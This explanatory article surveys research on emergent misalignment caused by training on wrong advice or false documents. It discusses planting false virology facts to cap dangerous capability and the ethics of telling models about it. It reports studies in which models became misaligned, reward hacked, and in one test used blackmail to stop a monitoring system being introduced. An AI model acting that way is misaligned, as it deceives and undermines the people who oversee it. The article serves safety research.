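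The effect can be large even in small models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 5% of test questions before training on wrong advice and to more than 40% afterwards.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. One feature that became more active after the training is normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

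Bad health advice can hurt people, so these models might have learned to be harmful rather than wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) used harmless errors about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mild error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one put it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico. Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to more than 60% after training on the most extreme.

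In all four subjects, the model misbehaved more when the training answers had been less believable to it. After training, it gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned the true answers a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the model misbehaves because it asserts things it represents as false.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones. Their grading may explain the conflict, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, and the team counted those as incoherent rather than misaligned.

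A second experiment bears more directly on capability caps. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts from recent news and trained models on a false version of each, using two sets of questions and answers. For the first set, they told the model writing it to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a detailed story of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these prompts before training. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it mostly came to represent the false version as true.

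If disbelief is the cause, a developer should plant consistent falsehoods in a model that never learned the truth. This combination of filtering and consistency also looked most promising for resisting attackers. But the researchers haven't tested it for misalignment, and they left out events after the model's training cutoff, which would have been the closest comparison.

A developer couldn't rely on screening the data either. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false news dataset, because the examples don't look harmful.

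### False documents and false advice

Training a model on a false virology paper might affect its conduct less than training it on bad advice, because the model only learns to predict the paper rather than to give bad answers as an assistant.

Some evidence suggests that the format and framing of harmful content affect how much misalignment it causes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical advice as programming exercises and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful answers placed in a prompt caused broad misalignment when presented as behaviour to continue, but much less when presented as evidence to consult. Neither study trained models on false documents, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list synthetic documents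 among the methods they did not test.

Training a model on documents about a behavior can change how the model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its tasks to get a high score. The text contained no demonstrations, yet training on it could raise or lower how often the models exploited such flaws.

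In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that the model would not become misaligned if it later learned to cheat. The model said that reward hacking was acceptable even when challenged. But even before it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more on one test, in which it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. After reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on programming tasks, its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents.

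These documents described how an AI should behave, so their effects may be a poor guide to the effects of documents about viruses. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' experiment with four dangerous topics, where resistance to harmful requests fell slightly. They did not run the kind of broad test that revealed emergent misalignment. A developer could easily run one by giving those 44 prompts to models trained on false documents and to models trained on the same number of true ones.

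Until someone runs that test, training on false documents looks safer than training on false answers, and false answers look riskiest in a model that still retains the correct information. Fool's Gold trains false answers into this kind of model. It also keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original model's when nobody is attacking it, so any broader misbehaviour might appear only after an attack.

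### Repairs that depend on the question

Emergent misalignment can seem easy to repair. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Mixing correct data into the original training set also helped. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were wrong.

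But a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers replaced the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" with a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

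The effect was stronger with insecure code. When it made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to format them as a Python string. Even training on 10,000 examples of good conversation afterwards did not fully remove the problem. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, did not fully remove it either, since harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could still bring out the misbehaviour.

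Pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AI doesn't seem to protect it from later misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained this way became misaligned after the same kinds of fine-tuning as other models.

For a model trained on falsified virology, the cue would probably be a question about viruses. A developer would therefore have to test how the model behaves in conversations with clinicians and vaccine researchers, as well as on general questions.

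### Whether to tell the model

When Wang and colleagues published their method in April 2025, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that misleading models this way is brittle, sets up adversarial dynamics and would make the models more paranoid and distressed. He compared such models to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned the propaganda and repeated it when appropriate but may not have believed it.

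Sam Marks, who proposed the project, accepted the concerns about adversarial dynamics and distress for widely deployed models, but not for models used only in research. He thought disclosure would remove most of the hazard. Suppose a virology professor announces on the first day that the course contains some false information, to trip up anyone who wants to make a bioweapon. Marks expected most people wouldn't consider this much of a violation and would still trust the professor on other subjects. A developer could likewise tell a model that some of its virology is false without saying which parts.

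Kulveit found this less reassuring. Lies in web text are unavoidable, but a developer chooses the fine-tuning data, so it is one of the closest things a model has to a trusted source. Admitting to lies there could lead the model to distrust everything it learns. (Kulveit noted that AI models wrote most of this part of the reply.) He also doubted that developers can lie only to research models. Safety tests have to resemble real use, so a deployed model may suspect that it is being tested and lied to. Marks conceded that he was uncertain about this. He wants deployed models to be able to believe people when it matters, for instance when a developer offers a misaligned model a deal.

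Marks asked whether Kulveit would object as strongly to false documents mixed into pretraining. He also asked whether a model would trust people less on other subjects if it knew that only the virology textbooks were fake. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same falsehoods, telling only one model about them, and comparing how readily each accepts true statements from the developer on other subjects.

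The later experiments by Slocum and colleagues give each of them some support on brittleness. Models kept plausible false beliefs when challenged, as Marks would expect, but simple questions and probes could often identify the planted claims.

Wang and colleagues recommend caution in using the technique outside research. They note that models often express discomfort about learning false information, and they leave open whether models have preferences that matter morally. They also worry that models that expect people to alter their beliefs will trust people less. If a developer uses the technique in a widely deployed model, Wang and colleagues recommend that the developer announce the decision publicly and tell the model that it was taught false information, though not necessarily which facts are false.

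Telling the model that some of its training data is false would probably weaken the cap only slightly, since models learn plausible claims even from documents labelled as false. Announcing the falsification publicly is a harder trade-off, because it would warn vaccine researchers to look elsewhere for virology information but also help attackers waste less time on the false answers.
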